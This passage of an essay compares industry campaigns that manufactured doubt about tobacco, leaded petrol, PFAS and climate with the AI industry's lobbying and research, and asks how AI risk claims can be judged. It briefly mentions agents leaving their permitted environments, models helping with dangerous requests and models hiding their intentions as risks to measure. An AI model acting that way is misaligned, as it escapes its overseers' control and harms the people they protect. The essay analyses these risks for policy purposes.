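Both sides are partly right because they want a test for different purposes. Anyone who accuses a company of deceit has to address intent. De Melo-Martín (2023), in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, accepts that intentions bear on moral blame and that studying cases afterwards is valuable, but preventing harm requires criteria that people can apply in advance. A regulator can avoid much of the problem by asking everyone for their data, their sponsor's name and the result that would change their mind.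 That would expose many of the methods used to manufacture doubt, and it would not silence honest critics.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Rule | Who held the data | What companies funded | Documented private knowledge | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ephedra | Government had to prove unreasonable risk | Metabolife held customers' complaints | A report on the injury data | Complaints on file, but timing unclear | Almost 7 years from first proposal to ban |
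| Cigarettes | Free sale; smokers had to prove harm in court | Mostly independent researchers | Over $200 million of research | Strong, from 1953 | Decades, with no agreed figure |
| Second-hand smoke | Governments had to justify restrictions | Independent researchers; Philip Morris withheld its own tests | Reviews, seminars and a front group | Strong | About 2½ years for the EPA report, partly for corrections |
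| Leaded petrol | No federal control until 1970; then the EPA had to show danger | An industry-funded laboratory | Most research on low exposure | None found about exhaust fumes | 45 years without federal power; industry's share unknown |
| Benzene | Regulator had to show significant risk | Both sides | Lawsuits and expert evidence | None known | 9½ years between rules, about 2½ of them in court |
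| PFAS | EPA needed evidence before ordering most tests | DuPont and 3M | Little published research | Strong, from the 1970s | Not measured; company findings at least 21 years ahead |
| Glyphosate | Maker had to show safety before sale | Monsanto and regulators | Apparent help in writing a review | Emails about authorship, not cancer | None shown |
| Climate | EPA could act on a sound forecast | Mostly public, including Exxon's papers | Advertisements, coalitions and think tanks | Strong for Exxon | Decades, inseparable from disputes over cost |
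| AI: SB 1047 | Proposed duties to test and report | Developers | Lobbying | None known | About 1 year for reporting rules |
| AI: pre-emption | State laws that Congress might override | Developers | Super PACs and lobbying | None known | None shown by late 2026 |
| AI: research funding | No single rule at stake | Developers | Grants, staff research and computing credits | Staff complaints, but no identified study | None traced |
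| Social media lawsuits | Plaintiffs must prove harm and fault | Platforms | Internal and joint research; sponsorships | Alleged, mainly against Meta | Not measured |
| Chatbot lawsuits | Families must prove harm and fault | OpenAI | No funding of doubt known | No withheld study known | Not measured |

Four rows contain strong evidence of private knowledge, and in all four, lawyers, whistleblowers or journalists had obtained company files. The blanks in other rows may mean that the companies had nothing to hide or that nobody has seen their files.

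The delays alone do not show how much manufactured doubt slowed each rule and how much other causes did. A long wait for regulation is also not evidence of deceit, as the benzene case shows.

### Why the signs are harder to read in AI

Much of the argument about AI concerns forecasts that neither disease statistics nor well-understood physics can settle, so a sincere expert can put the probability of catastrophe very low without distorting any data. A person who calls catastrophic risk speculative may meet three of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, since the stakes are high, an error would favour developers and the public would bear most of the harm. But it is hard to show that the person has also broken an established standard, because none exists for forecasting AI disasters.

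Other claims about AI can be checked. A developer can measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests in tests, how often an agent leaves its permitted environment, and how many users show signs of suicidal planning. A company that misreported those numbers would be manufacturing doubt in the ordinary sense, even if the larger forecast stayed uncertain. Judging such claims one at a time makes more sense than asking whether the whole AI industry resembles the tobacco industry.

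People can also easily set impossible standards by accident when a harm is only forecast. Someone who accepts only an actual mass-casualty attack as evidence has set a standard that no ethical experiment could meet. Someone who assumes every well-behaved model is hiding its intentions makes the opposite mistake, because no test result could count as evidence against the danger. Both could say beforehand what would change their minds, such as a model improving volunteers' performance on a harmless laboratory task by a given amount.

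The shortage of internal documents is only weak evidence against deception so far. Research based on the cigarette companies' papers first appeared more than 40 years after the Plaza Hotel meeting. In the invented figures used earlier, 60% of deceptive campaigns leave contradictory statements in the files. If only 5% of such evidence had come out, finding none would lower a 10% suspicion to about 9.7%. Finding none after a search of all the files would lower it to about 4%. Lawsuits against AI companies may open more files. But if companies have learned from earlier cases to avoid risky studies, as a former researcher alleges of Meta, even a full search would reveal less than the tobacco papers did.

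AI companies also disagree in public far more than the cigarette makers did when they issued the "Frank Statement" together. Anthropic funded a campaign for stricter oversight, while investors and an OpenAI executive funded a rival one. A company that hides a danger therefore risks exposure by a competitor with the skill to find it and the money to publicise it. But competitors have their own interests, and may exaggerate a rival's faults or keep quiet about a danger they share. A public quarrel among developers can also persuade legislators that the experts cannot agree, even if every developer is sincere.

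This openness lets outsiders compare, without a court order, what a developer reports about its own models with what its trade association tells legislators. If the developer describes a danger that the association calls imaginary, legislators can ask the company which statement it stands by. The contradiction would not prove deceit, because a trade association speaks for many members and may not consult them all. But the company would be harder to excuse if it kept funding the denial after someone had pointed out the contradiction.
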